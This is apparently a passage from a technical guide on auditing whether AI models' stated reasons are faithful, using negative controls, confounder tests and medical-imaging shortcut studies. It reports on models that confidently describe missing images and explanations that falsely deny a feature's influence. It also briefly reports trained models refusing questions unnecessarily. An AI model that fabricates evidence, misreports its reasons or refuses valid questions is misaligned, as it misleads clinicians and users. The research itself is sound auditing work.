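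The auditor can look for this by comparing patients with the same diagnosis. Researchers had already proposed such checks for confounded predictions, for example in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019). Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed a version called the partial confounder test, which needs only the model's outputs, the true diagnoses and the variable under suspicion:

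1. Estimate how the site depends on the diagnosis.
2. Shuffle the site codes among patients many times, in a way that preserves this relationship but breaks any further link with the outputs.
3. Calculate R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the site explains, for the real codes and for each shuffle.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffles with an R² at least as high as the real one.

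The test is closely related to the conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues. It requires a good estimate of how the site depends on the diagnosis, but no assumptions about the distribution of the model's outputs. Simpler methods, such as a partial rank correlation, can produce many false positives when the outputs are even slightly irregular.

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021), an earlier version of the work, applies the test to a model that predicts autism from brain scans taken at many centres. The centre explained only 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis, but it explained 16.9% of the variation in the model's outputs, more than the diagnosis did (12.6%). The 16.9% is inflated because a variable with many categories always explains some variation by chance. The p-value (below 0.0001) accounts for this because the shuffled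 codes have the same categories. Some association with the centre remained after Spisak used two standard methods to remove it from the scans.

The test needs a fairly large sample to find small influences. In Spisak's simulations, when a variable explained about 4% of the variation in the outputs, the test detected it at least 94% of the time with 1,000 cases, but only 17% to 54% of the time with 100.

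To adapt the test to a stated reason, the auditor first holds the cited feature constant instead of the diagnosis, and then holds both constant. If the association with the site disappears only when both are held constant, other real signs of disease are a plausible explanation. If it remains even then, she has more reason to suspect the scanner or the marker.

Even that doesn't prove the model uses a shortcut. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) studied models that receive an X-ray but not the patient's race. One model had to identify X-rays with no abnormality. Among patients who had an abnormality, it wrongly cleared 25% of Black patients and 19% of White patients. The researchers resampled the test data so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and disease rates. The figures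 became 21% and 20%, so most of the gap came from differences between the patients in the test set. But for fluid around the lungs, a gap in false alarms remained after resampling (16% for Black patients and 22% for White patients).

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) distinguishes three ways in which groups can differ in medical data:

- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group.
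- **Presentation:** the same disease looks different, perhaps because doctors diagnose one group later.
- **Annotation:** doctors label the groups by different standards, as can happen when hospitals have different diagnostic practices.

Comparing patients with the same recorded diagnosis deals with the first of these but not the other two. If pneumonia is more advanced by the time patients reach site A, the model should give them higher scores. If site A's doctors merely diagnose pneumonia more readily, a model trained on their labels may learn to raise its score whenever an image looks like it came from site A, which is a shortcut. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) considers some differences in prevalence and presentation fair for a model to use. An auditor can't tell from the data alone which kind of difference is present because, as *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) points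 out, one can always construct opposing causal models that fit the same dataset equally well. The auditor needs someone who knows how each hospital selects, scans and diagnoses its patients.

### Outcomes the model should not predict

An auditor can also look in the records for negative control outcomes, which the model should not be able to predict. For a model that reads knee X-rays, a clear example is whether the patient drinks beer, which some models in the next section can predict. Most negative control outcomes are less clear-cut because they are correlated with the outcome the model is supposed to predict. A model that screens for depression will partly predict anxiety too, since many patients have both.

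Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, therefore proposes a relative standard. A model has discriminant validity if it predicts every permissible proxy better than it predicts the impermissible one. A permissible proxy is a recorded outcome that reasonably stands in for the intended target, which may be impossible to observe. For a law school that wants to admit students who will succeed, these might be first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. An impermissible proxy is a variable the model shouldn't predict, such as race or gender.

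Coston measures prediction by a loss, which is higher when the prediction is worse. With log loss, a model that gives an event a probability of 0.8 has a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't. If L(Ỹ) is the loss for the impermissible proxy and L(Yⱼ) the loss for permissible proxy j, loss discriminance means that:

E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for every j

A score meant to predict grades isn't a probability of being white, so the losses need a common scale. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits a separate logistic curve for each outcome on held-out data to convert the score into that outcome's probability. The loss then reflects how much someone could learn about the outcome from the score.

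With one permissible proxy, the test takes the difference between the two losses for each person and checks whether the differences tend to be positive. With several permissible proxies, it ranks each person's losses from lowest to highest and compares the impermissible proxy's average rank with its rank after random shuffling.

The null hypothesis in this test is that the model predicts the forbidden variable at least as well as a permissible one, whereas in most bias audits the null hypothesis is that there is no problem. Passing the test is therefore evidence in the model's favour, but a model may not pass either because it is at fault or because the sample is too small.

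### Race, gender and law school grades

Coston trained a logistic regression to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. Its only inputs were their undergraduate grades and their scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. The table shows the AUC of the model's score for each outcome, which is the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

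| Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The test established discriminant validity for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best predicted for only 2.4%. It didn't do so for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. A second model, trained to keep an adversary from recovering race, also failed the test.

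The 91% is less striking because 93% of the people in the data were white. If a score carried no information, Platt scaling would give everyone a 93% probability of being white and about a 50% probability of above-median grades. The loss for every white person would be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades, so race would seem better predicted for 93% of people. Coston presents calibration as a way to remove such effects of base rates, but it doesn't remove this one.

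The paper's analysis of income illustrates the problem. About 8% of applicants came from the highest income group. The model's score barely distinguished them from the others (AUC 0.54), but the score had a lower loss for income than for grades in 92% of cases, so the model didn't pass for income either. The result for race is more credible because its AUC was high, at 0.89, and AUC doesn't depend on how common each group is. An auditor could reduce the problem by dividing each loss by the loss from always predicting the base rate, though this isn't part of Coston's method.

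Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score didn't pass for age (p close to 1). For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 after correcting for testing two variables. An appendix gives a p-value near zero for the same comparison, which would pass, so the result for race is best treated as unsettled.

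Passing would have proved little. Re-arrest depends on where the police patrol and whom they stop, as well as on who commits crimes, so a score can predict re-arrest better than race does and still be a poor measure of reoffending. The data also exclude defendants who stayed in jail, even though courts would use the score on them too.

The test gives indirect evidence about whether a stated reason is causal. If a law school's model gives academic promise as its reason for favouring an applicant, but its scores correlate much more strongly with race than with grades, the explanation needs further checking. The test examines the scores as a whole, so it can't show which of the model's individual explanations are wrong.

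### Why predicting a variable doesn't prove that the model uses it

The law school model never received anyone's race. It combined two numbers correlated with race in the data, so almost any score built from them would have predicted race to some degree. This may be a good reason not to use the model, but a statement such as "I rated this applicant highly for her LSAT score" could still be entirely faithful. The objection would then be to using the LSAT.

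The same caution applies to evidence from inside a model. A common test takes a neural network trained to detect disease, freezes everything except its final layer, and trains a new final layer to predict race. If the new layer can predict race, the network's internal features contain information about race. Glocker and colleagues argue that this result is necessary but not sufficient to show that the disease model uses race.

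Suppose a network has two internal features, x₁ and x₂, and its disease score is x₁ + x₂. If x₁ − x₂ reveals the patient's sex, a new final layer could predict sex perfectly by computing that difference. But the sum and the difference can be statistically independent, in which case the disease score contains no information about sex.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* gives more weight to what the features contain. It reports that disease models for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images encode information about age, race and sex, and it links this to unequal performance between groups. Such information makes a shortcut possible and is a good reason to look for one, but evidence about the model's output is needed to show that the model takes it.

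### Correcting the bias with two controls

The controls described so far can only detect bias. With both a negative control exposure and a negative control outcome, an auditor can sometimes estimate the bias and subtract it. Shi and colleagues derive this correction for the simple case where all relationships are linear. Applying it to a model's stated reasons is an adaptation of their method.

Suppose the auditor of the hiring model has only last year's applications and scores. She wants to know how much a forklift licence (A) raised the model's score (Y). Licensed applicants also tended to write more polished applications, because the colleges that trained them helped with the writing. Nobody recorded how polished each application was, so this is a hidden variable (U). She has two controls:

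- **Z, the control exposure:** whether the applicant attended a CV-writing workshop. The model was never told this.
- **W, the control outcome:** a spelling score from a separate program. A licence doesn't improve anyone's spelling.

Leaving out the constants, the average relationships are:

Y = bA + pU

W = qU

U = rA + sZ

Here b is the effect of the licence, which she wants to know. She can't fit the first two equations because she has no data on U. But she can replace U with rA + sZ:

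Y = (b + pr)A + psZ

W = qrA + qsZ

Both equations contain only recorded variables, so she can fit them by ordinary regression. The coefficients of A and Z are dYA and dYZ in the equation for Y, and dWA and dWZ in the equation for W. Then dYA = b + pr, where b is the effect she wants to estimate and pr is the bias from the polished writing.

The licence doesn't affect spelling, so its coefficient in the spelling equation, dWA = qr, comes entirely from polish. This would equal the bias if polish mattered as much for the spelling score as for the model's score. The workshop shows how much the two differ, since dYZ / dWZ = ps / qs = p / q. Multiplying gives the bias, qr × p / q = pr, and so:

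effect = dYA − dWA × dYZ / dWZ

Suppose the regressions give dYA = 0.30, dWA = 0.10, dYZ = 0.10 and dWZ = 0.05. Polish then affects the model's score twice as much as it affects the spelling score (dYZ / dWZ = 0.10 / 0.05 = 2). The bias is dWA × 2 = 0.20, so the effect of the licence is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The licence helped applicants, but its effect is only a third of the uncorrected estimate of 0.30. If the auditor had used only the spelling score and subtracted dWA = 0.10, she would have removed only half of the bias.

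Standard software can do the same calculation in two stages. It first predicts W from A and Z and then regresses Y on A and the predicted W. The coefficient of A in the second stage is the corrected effect.

*An Introduction to Negative Control and Proximal Causal Learning* (Shi, 2022) gives a medical example. A study of 5,735 critically ill patients had found that right heart catheterisation, a procedure for measuring blood flow and pressure in the heart, was harmful, but doctors may have used it on the sickest patients. Ordinary adjustment gave an estimated loss of 1.29 days of survival (0.75 to 1.83). Using blood acidity and blood sodium as the two negative controls reduced the estimated loss to 0.44 days, with an interval that included zero. Swapping the roles of the controls gave almost the same result (0.40 days), as it should if the assumptions hold.

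### When the correction fails

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The workshop affects the model's score only through polish or the licence.
- Neither the licence nor the workshop affects the spelling score except through polish.
- Polish is the only hidden link between these variables.
- The relationships are linear, and polish adds the same amount to the score with or without a licence.
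- The workshop and the spelling score are both related to polish, so dWZ isn't zero.

The estimate is also unreliable when dWZ is close to zero, because the formula divides by it. If the true dWZ in the example were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the effect would be −0.03. If it were 0.07, the effect would be 0.16. An auditor with a few hundred applications might not be able to tell these values of dWZ apart.

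A second hidden variable can make the corrected estimate less accurate than the uncorrected one. *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in linear models. Suppose older applicants attend fewer workshops but spell better, and age is unrelated to licences or the model's score. This could lower dWZ from 0.05 to 0.02 without changing the other coefficients. The formula would then give an effect of −0.20 when the true effect is 0.10, an error of 0.30. The uncorrected estimate was off by only 0.20. Cobzaru and colleagues tentatively recommend choosing controls that are positively associated with each other. If the second hidden variable instead affects the licence and the score but neither control, the correction can't remove the bias it causes.

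They take it for granted that the analyst has chosen controls with no direct effects, which is a riskier assumption when the subject is a model. Suppose the workshop gives everyone the same CV template, and the hiring model has learned to reward or penalise that template. The workshop now affects the score by a route that bypasses polish. If k is the size of this direct effect, dYZ becomes ps + k, and the true effect of the licence is 0.10 + 2k. The same four coefficients are then compatible with very different conclusions:

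| Direct effect of the template (k) | Bias from polish | Effect of the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| −0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |

Keeping a variable out of the input therefore isn't enough to make it safe for this correction. A hospital's site code is useful for detecting shortcuts because the site leaves marks that the model may read. If the model does read them, using the code makes the correction invalid, unless those marks are the hidden variable and the control outcome also responds to them. An auditor who reports a corrected effect should also report how large a direct effect would overturn it. In this example, a penalty of 0.05 for the template would mean the licence had no effect.

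## Shortcut learning in medical imaging

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a model's training data but that the developers don't want the model to use. Medical imaging has some of the best-documented examples. It is also a good place to try negative controls, because doctors usually know which part of an image should matter for a diagnosis.

The older models in this section output a score without an explanation. Their developers made the causal claim by presenting the score as a response to signs of disease. Newer models describe what an image supposedly shows, and the same controls apply to those descriptions.

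### Hospitals, chest drains and COVID-19

John Zech and colleagues gave an early warning about shortcut learning in a 2018 study of pneumonia detection. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) note in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that early work of this kind showed that neural networks can distinguish between chest X-rays from different hospitals.

A model's ability to recognize which hospital an image came from becomes a shortcut when the disease is more common at one hospital. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 radiographs, and 300 patients have pneumonia at the first but only 10 at the second. A model that gives every image from the first hospital a high score and every image from the second a low one has an AUC of 0.78, although it can't detect pneumonia. Its AUC within either hospital is 0.5, so testing the hospitals separately would reveal the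 shortcut.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described another shortcut in 2020. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Many radiographs labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, which is easier to detect than a thin rim of air. A model that relies on the drain will find patients who have already been treated and miss those who still need treatment. Comparing its accuracy in patients with and without a drain would reveal this reliance. Testing it at a new hospital might not, because doctors there use drains too.

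During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took their positive and negative radiographs from different sources, so any difference between the sources also distinguished the two groups. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) copied this design, using 408 radiographs of COVID-19 patients from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 radiographs from one American hospital. The models performed well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Performance on the Spanish images did not improve with simpler networks, or when patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

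To find out what the models were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped laterality markers, the symbols that label the left or right side of the body, between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a significantly smaller effect. This control is an early example of a sham edit. The patches matched the markers in size but lacked their sharp, bright lettering, so the control doesn't rule out that any lettering would have had some effect.

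Even the performance that remained on the Spanish data may not have come from signs of disease. In both datasets, networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in similar ways. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that detects sex will do better than chance in both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, and that a good result on outside data doesn't prove that a model is sound.

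Zhang and colleagues compared two COVID-19 models trained on datasets of similar size. The first had an AUC of 1.00 on images from its own dataset, but 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. The second model's positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same months. It had an AUC of 0.78 on its own data and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

The researchers suspected that the first model had learned differences in contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine and its settings. To check, they trained detector networks on 46,894 normal radiographs after altering the contrast or sharpness of half of them. None of the patients had a recorded disease, so the detectors couldn't learn anything about COVID-19. Each detector then had to pass what amount to a negative and a positive control. On the second model's training data, where neither shortcut should exist, the AUCs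 were between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers added the shortcut deliberately, the detectors separated the groups perfectly. On the first model's training data, the detectors separated COVID-19 patients from the others with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast.

Without negative controls, auditors may report shortcuts that don't exist. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 12 shortcut detection methods on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three of the methods reported one every time. On a set of real chest radiographs, 6 to 8 of 13 methods indicated that networks encoded the patient's sex. Without the three faulty methods, the count was 3 to 5 of 10.

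### Removing the diagnostic region

If a model detects lung disease from the lungs, it should fail on images that don't show them. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested this on 93,203 chest radiographs from Spain and five conditions, including pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained the same type of network on five versions of the images:

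- the full image;
- the lungs blacked out along their outline;
- a rectangle around the lungs blacked out;
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline;
- only the rectangle around the lungs.

The rectangles matter because a black patch shaped like a lung still shows the lung's size and whether its outline is abnormal.

Networks trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle blacked out had an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for effusion. The researchers also predicted each condition from birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam to see how much of this performance could come from basic facts about the patient. These predictions had AUCs of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so the edges of the images must contain other useful information.

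The networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. For pneumonia, effusion and collapsed lung tissue, their AUCs on the lungs alone were near or below 0.5. This suggests that the networks relied on cues outside the lungs, but some of the failure may have occurred because a lung cut out against a black background is unlike anything in their training data. Blacking out an equally large region elsewhere would be a fairer comparison, as a sham edit is for text.

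Disease can also be visible outside the lungs, as with fluid around them or an enlarged heart between them. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 images in the various versions. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, in an image where only the lungs were missing. The networks were evidently using something that a trained reader does not, though the resident may have missed medical signs that were there.

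Shortcuts are often specific to one dataset, so the researchers also tested their networks on American radiographs. AUCs for the networks trained on images without lungs fell to between 0.51 and 0.63. Part of the drop is probably because these networks were tested on full images, which were not in their training data. But the networks trained on full images also reached only 0.56 to 0.72.

### Predicting beer from a knee radiograph

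Another approach keeps the whole image and changes the outcome to be predicted. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from a knee radiograph whether a patient drank beer or ate refried beans. These are negative control outcomes, because neither habit should change a knee in a way that a network could recognise.

The networks succeeded to some extent, with AUCs of 0.63 for refried beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that there were more than 25,000 radiographs. Chance is not a plausible explanation with that many images, and the researchers also rejected it.

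Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, names differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site as confounders. Diets and hospitals' X-ray machines both vary by region. When the researchers tried to remove such cues, the networks learned others. The networks could also predict the year a radiograph was taken.

Some of the cues may be real facts about the patient. Bones and drinking habits both vary with sex and age. Suppose a study has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women drink beer. A network that correctly recognised sex from the knee, and nothing else, would predict beer drinking with an AUC of 0.60, but this would not be evidence that beer affects knees.

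"Impossible outcome" is therefore a slightly misleading name for this kind of control, since the outcome and the image can share causes. The beer result shows how well a network can predict an outcome from these radiographs using age, sex, hospital and equipment, when there is no relevant disease to detect. If another network predicted a knee disease from the same images with an AUC of 0.73, its developers would need further evidence that it had found the disease. They could compare it with a prediction from the patient's records, as Sourget and colleagues did, or test it among patients of the same age and sex at one site.

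Hill and colleagues trained new networks to predict beer drinking and bean eating, so their experiment tests the dataset and the training method. Like Glocker and colleagues, they caution that a network that can learn such cues may not use them for another task. To test an existing diagnostic model, an auditor could apply the partial confounder test with beer drinking in place of the site code.

### When a heat map marks the right place

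Developers often justify a model's output with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to that output. A separate calculation produces the map, so it isn't a reason the model states, but people read it as one. They take a bright patch on the lung to mean that the model relied on the lung and that the rest of the image mattered little.

The eye photographs in *Mask of Truth* show how such a map can mislead. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. They look at how much of the disc its central hollow, the cup, takes up. The size of the disc alone isn't a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on 1,345 photographs with the same kinds of masking as before:

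| Version of the photograph | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Disc blacked out | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc blacked out | 0.44 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only the rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |

These networks pass the masking test, performing best when they see only the optic disc and close to chance without it. The researchers also made heat maps with SHAP, a method that covers blocks of an image and measures how the output changes. The maps marked the disc, as a doctor would hope, and also the edges of the photograph, where the dataset's three cameras leave different traces.

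They then enlarged the masks for the glaucoma patients only. The network trained on discs alone reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, although its performance should have changed little if disc size didn't matter. Enlarging this mask also uncovers a thin ring of retina around the disc, which the network could have used to identify these patients. But the network trained with the disc blacked out also improved at first when its black patch was enlarged, and a larger patch uncovers nothing. Together, the results suggest that the networks respond to size.

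A heat map can't reveal this fault, because the size of the disc and the cup's share of it are properties of the same part of the image. It also can't easily show a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as contrast. To test the claim that a model uses the cup, an auditor would need edited photographs. Enlarging the cup while the disc stays the same size should change the score, but enlarging both in proportion shouldn't.

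Heat maps also need their own negative control. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, destroying what it had learned, and got nearly the same map. Such a map probably traces edges in the image rather than the model's reasons. The knee study offers a similar check, since a heat map for a prediction about beer can't be marking a medical sign. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a critical essay on the language of AI, calls the refried-bean network's heat maps spurious.

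### Adding disease to a radiograph

*RoentMod* describes a tool that edits a real chest radiograph according to a written instruction, such as to add a mass to the right lung. Cooke and colleagues used the tool to test whether adding one disease changes a model's scores for other diseases. If a model's pneumonia score reflects only pneumonia, adding a hernia shouldn't raise it.

The researchers first had two radiology readers check 800 edited images without knowing the editing instructions. The readers judged 93% of the images realistic. For six conditions, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of images. The tool failed more often with emphysema and small lung nodules, so the researchers dropped both.

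They then took radiographs with no recorded findings and made six edited versions of each, adding one disease per version. Four existing models scored the originals and the edited versions. All four changed their scores for diseases that the researchers hadn't added. Ark+, the model with the fewest such changes, still raised its scores for all findings by 20 to 58 percentile points when the researchers added a lung mass. An increase of that size could move a patient from the middle of the ranking for another disease to near the top.

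Some of these changes may have been correct. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of images whose instruction named a different disease, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs (oedema), which heart failure often causes. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart in those images was probably right. Adding oedema also changed the hernia scores, which is better evidence of shortcut learning because oedema gives no medical reason to expect a hernia.

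The editing tool itself could also be the cause, because Cooke and colleagues compared the edited images only with the originals. They found no major change in the distribution of brightness, and individual pixels changed only in the expected region. But Zhang and colleagues had already tested RoentGen, the image generator that RoentMod is built on. Their contrast detector separated RoentGen's normal radiographs from real ones almost perfectly, although the images looked convincing. The difference may be smaller for RoentMod because it starts from a real image.

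Two of the models, including Ark+, tended to report oedema whichever disease the researchers had added, as they would if the editor left a trace that resembled oedema. A sham edit could show whether the editor leaves such a trace, for example by running each radiograph through it with an instruction to keep the image normal.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on real and edited radiographs together. In internal tests, its AUCs were 3% to 19% higher than those of a comparable model trained only on real radiographs. In external tests, they were higher for five of six diseases. Its scores for unrelated diseases also mostly stopped rising. But every edited image contained exactly one added disease, and the new model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, a weaker shortcut than the original and in the opposite direction.

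### Questions about missing images

Vision-language models answer questions about an image, often with an explanation that cites details of the image. The simplest negative control is to leave the image out. If the model still cites a shadow on the left lung, the explanation is unfaithful, because there was no shadow to influence the answer.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions like "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions common in evaluations, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from missing medical images, it reported disease far more often than a normal result.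 Its frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

Without images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six standard benchmarks. In the same study, a small text-only model trained on the questions from a chest radiograph benchmark outperformed all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were comparable to, and sometimes indistinguishable from, those of models given the radiographs. A detailed description of a radiograph is therefore poor evidence that the model based its answer on the radiograph.

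The wording of such a test can affect its result. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. An auditor who tells the model that the image is missing will therefore underestimate how well it can answer without the image.

More recent models do better on at least one version of the test. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) gave nine current commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a plain grey image with each of 183 medical questions. None reported the disease, and all asked for a better image. The instructions had included this as a possible response, so the contrast with *Mirage* may be due as much to the prompt as to progress in the models.

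Models have more trouble detecting a wrong image than a blank one. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could detect medical notes paired with the wrong image. The best, Claude 3.5, caught 35.0% of the mismatches, and Qwen2-VL caught 1.0%. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models in ten subject areas, including chest radiographs. The models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of questions that came with a blank or wrong image. Training them to decline such questions reduced the rate to between 3% and 18%. The trained models gave no unsupported answers when the image was blank, and most of their remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's radiograph. The training also led to unnecessary refusals, with four trained versions of one model declining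 between 3.5% and 25% of questions whose image was correct.

### Swapping, covering and erasing the evidence

A blank image differs from a radiograph in every respect, so a model can pass the blank-image test and still ignore the disease in a real image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) therefore made smaller changes to the images. They asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs.

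One test replaced the radiograph with another patient's. If the first patient had pneumonia and the second didn't, a correct "yes" should become "no". The control used a second patient with the same diagnosis, so the answer should stay the same. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything. The four systems that did respond to the disease changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the diagnosis was reversed, and 18% to 26% when it stayed the same. They therefore repeated their original answer about half the time when the reversed diagnosis had made it wrong.

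The researchers also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the disease. They compared this with a black patch of the same size in a corner of the image or in a matched position, usually the mirrored spot on the other side of the chest. The table shows how many correct answers changed for three of the models.

| Model | Marked region covered | Matched region covered | Corner covered |
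|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

The conclusion for Qwen3-VL depends on the choice of control. Covering the disease seems to have a moderate effect compared with covering the corner, but the comparison with covering the matched region shows that most of that effect could come from covering any part of the chest. The matched region is more comparable because covering it usually hides similar tissue.

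But the opposite lung isn't always irrelevant, because oedema often affects both lungs and a patch there may hide real evidence. For this condition, the matched patch left only 42% to 67% of the three models' correct answers unchanged. Overdetermination is also a problem. Some patients had several marked regions, and the researchers covered only one at a time, so the others could still support the answer. Among patients with a single region, covering it changed 37.6% of Gemma's correct answers, more than the 29.8% in the table, although the figure for Qwen3-VL was lower.

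Gurram and colleagues went a step further and erased the disease. In 219 images, including colonoscopies, radiographs and brain scans, they used software to fill the diseased area with plausible tissue. For the control edit, the same software filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the disease intact. They call their measure the evidence sensitivity gap:

gap = P(model denies the disease | disease erased) − P(model denies the disease | control edit)

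Declining to decide counts as a denial. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and so does one that denies disease whenever an image looks edited. Gemini 4, the best of the nine commercial models, denied the disease in 58.9% of the erased images and 11.9% of the control images, a gap of 0.47; the lowest gap was 0.27. The nine models were correct on 83% to 89% of the images that still showed the disease, but they also reported it in 41% to 62% of the images from which the researchers had erased it.

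Some of these reports may have been right. Two specialists examined 36 of the erased images and still saw the disease in 16. On the other 20, the commercial models reported it 43.3% of the time, so incomplete erasure doesn't explain the whole problem. Vague questions also contributed, since the correct answer to "Is there an abnormality?" may be "yes" for some other reason. On questions that named the disease, the models still reported it in 38% to 54% of erased images.

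The researchers then trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased and control images. Its gap was 0.76, far above that of any commercial model. On pairs of unedited frames from the same colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, it scored 0.24, the same as before training, while Gemini 4 scored 0.47. A later version did well on such pairs only after they added unedited images to the training. It scored 0.61 at a new hospital, against 0.53 for Gemini 4, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that scores well on edited images may therefore not do well on real ones.

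### Which test catches which shortcut

In the table below, "caught" and "missed" refer to results from the studies above. The other entries are inferences from how each shortcut works.

| Shortcut | Masking the diagnostic region | Impossible outcome | Edited images | Outside test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital identity | Should catch it, because traces of the hospital remain at the edges | Should catch it if the outcome varies by hospital | Catch only the traces that the auditor thinks to edit | Should catch it, unless the new data link hospital and disease in the same way |
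| Chest drains | May catch it, because part of the tube lies outside the lungs | Would probably miss it | Should catch it if the auditor adds or removes a drain | Would probably miss it, because drains are a common treatment |
| Markers on COVID-19 radiographs | Should catch it | May catch it if the outcome varies by data source | Caught | Caught, but other shortcuts, such as patient positioning, carried over |
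| Contrast and sharpness | Should catch it, because both remain visible outside the lungs | Should catch it if the outcome varies with the equipment | Should catch it if the editor has no side effects on either | Caught |
| Size of the optic disc | Missed | Would probably miss it | Caught when the researchers enlarged the masks | May miss it if disc size and diagnosis are related there too |
| Other diseases in the same image | May miss it if both diseases are in the masked region | Would probably miss it | Caught, though side effects of the editor may have contributed | May miss it, because the same diseases occur together elsewhere |
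| Answering from the question alone | Caught | Does not apply | Caught | Would probably miss it, because similar questions allow the same guesses |

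## Scoring the explanations without bias

Editing an input shows how a feature affects the answer. To judge a stated reason, an auditor also has to decide what the explanation claims about that feature. Misreading the explanation can make a faithful one look unfaithful, or the reverse.

An explanation can contain a feature without giving it as a reason. Suppose the hiring model rejects a forklift driver, and the auditor wants to know whether its explanation cites the postcode:

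| Sentence in the explanation | What it does with the postcode | Cited feature? |
|---|---|---|
| "The applicant lives in NE4 and has no forklift licence." | Repeats it | No |
| "NE4 is too far from the warehouse." | Gives it as a reason | Yes |
| "I saw the NE4 postcode, but it played no part." | Dismisses it | No |

Readers could disagree about the first sentence, which comes close to listing the postcode as a second objection. According to the third sentence, the postcode had no effect. If changing the postcode changes the decision, that is false, which is worse than leaving the postcode out. An auditor who checks only whether the explanation mentions the postcode would count this false denial as faithful.

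### Keyword rules

The simplest way to score explanations is to search them for keywords. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of hint tests on open-weight models, counted a hint from a professor as acknowledged if the text contained "professor", "expert" or "authority". This method misses paraphrases, such as a remark that the person asking seems knowledgeable.

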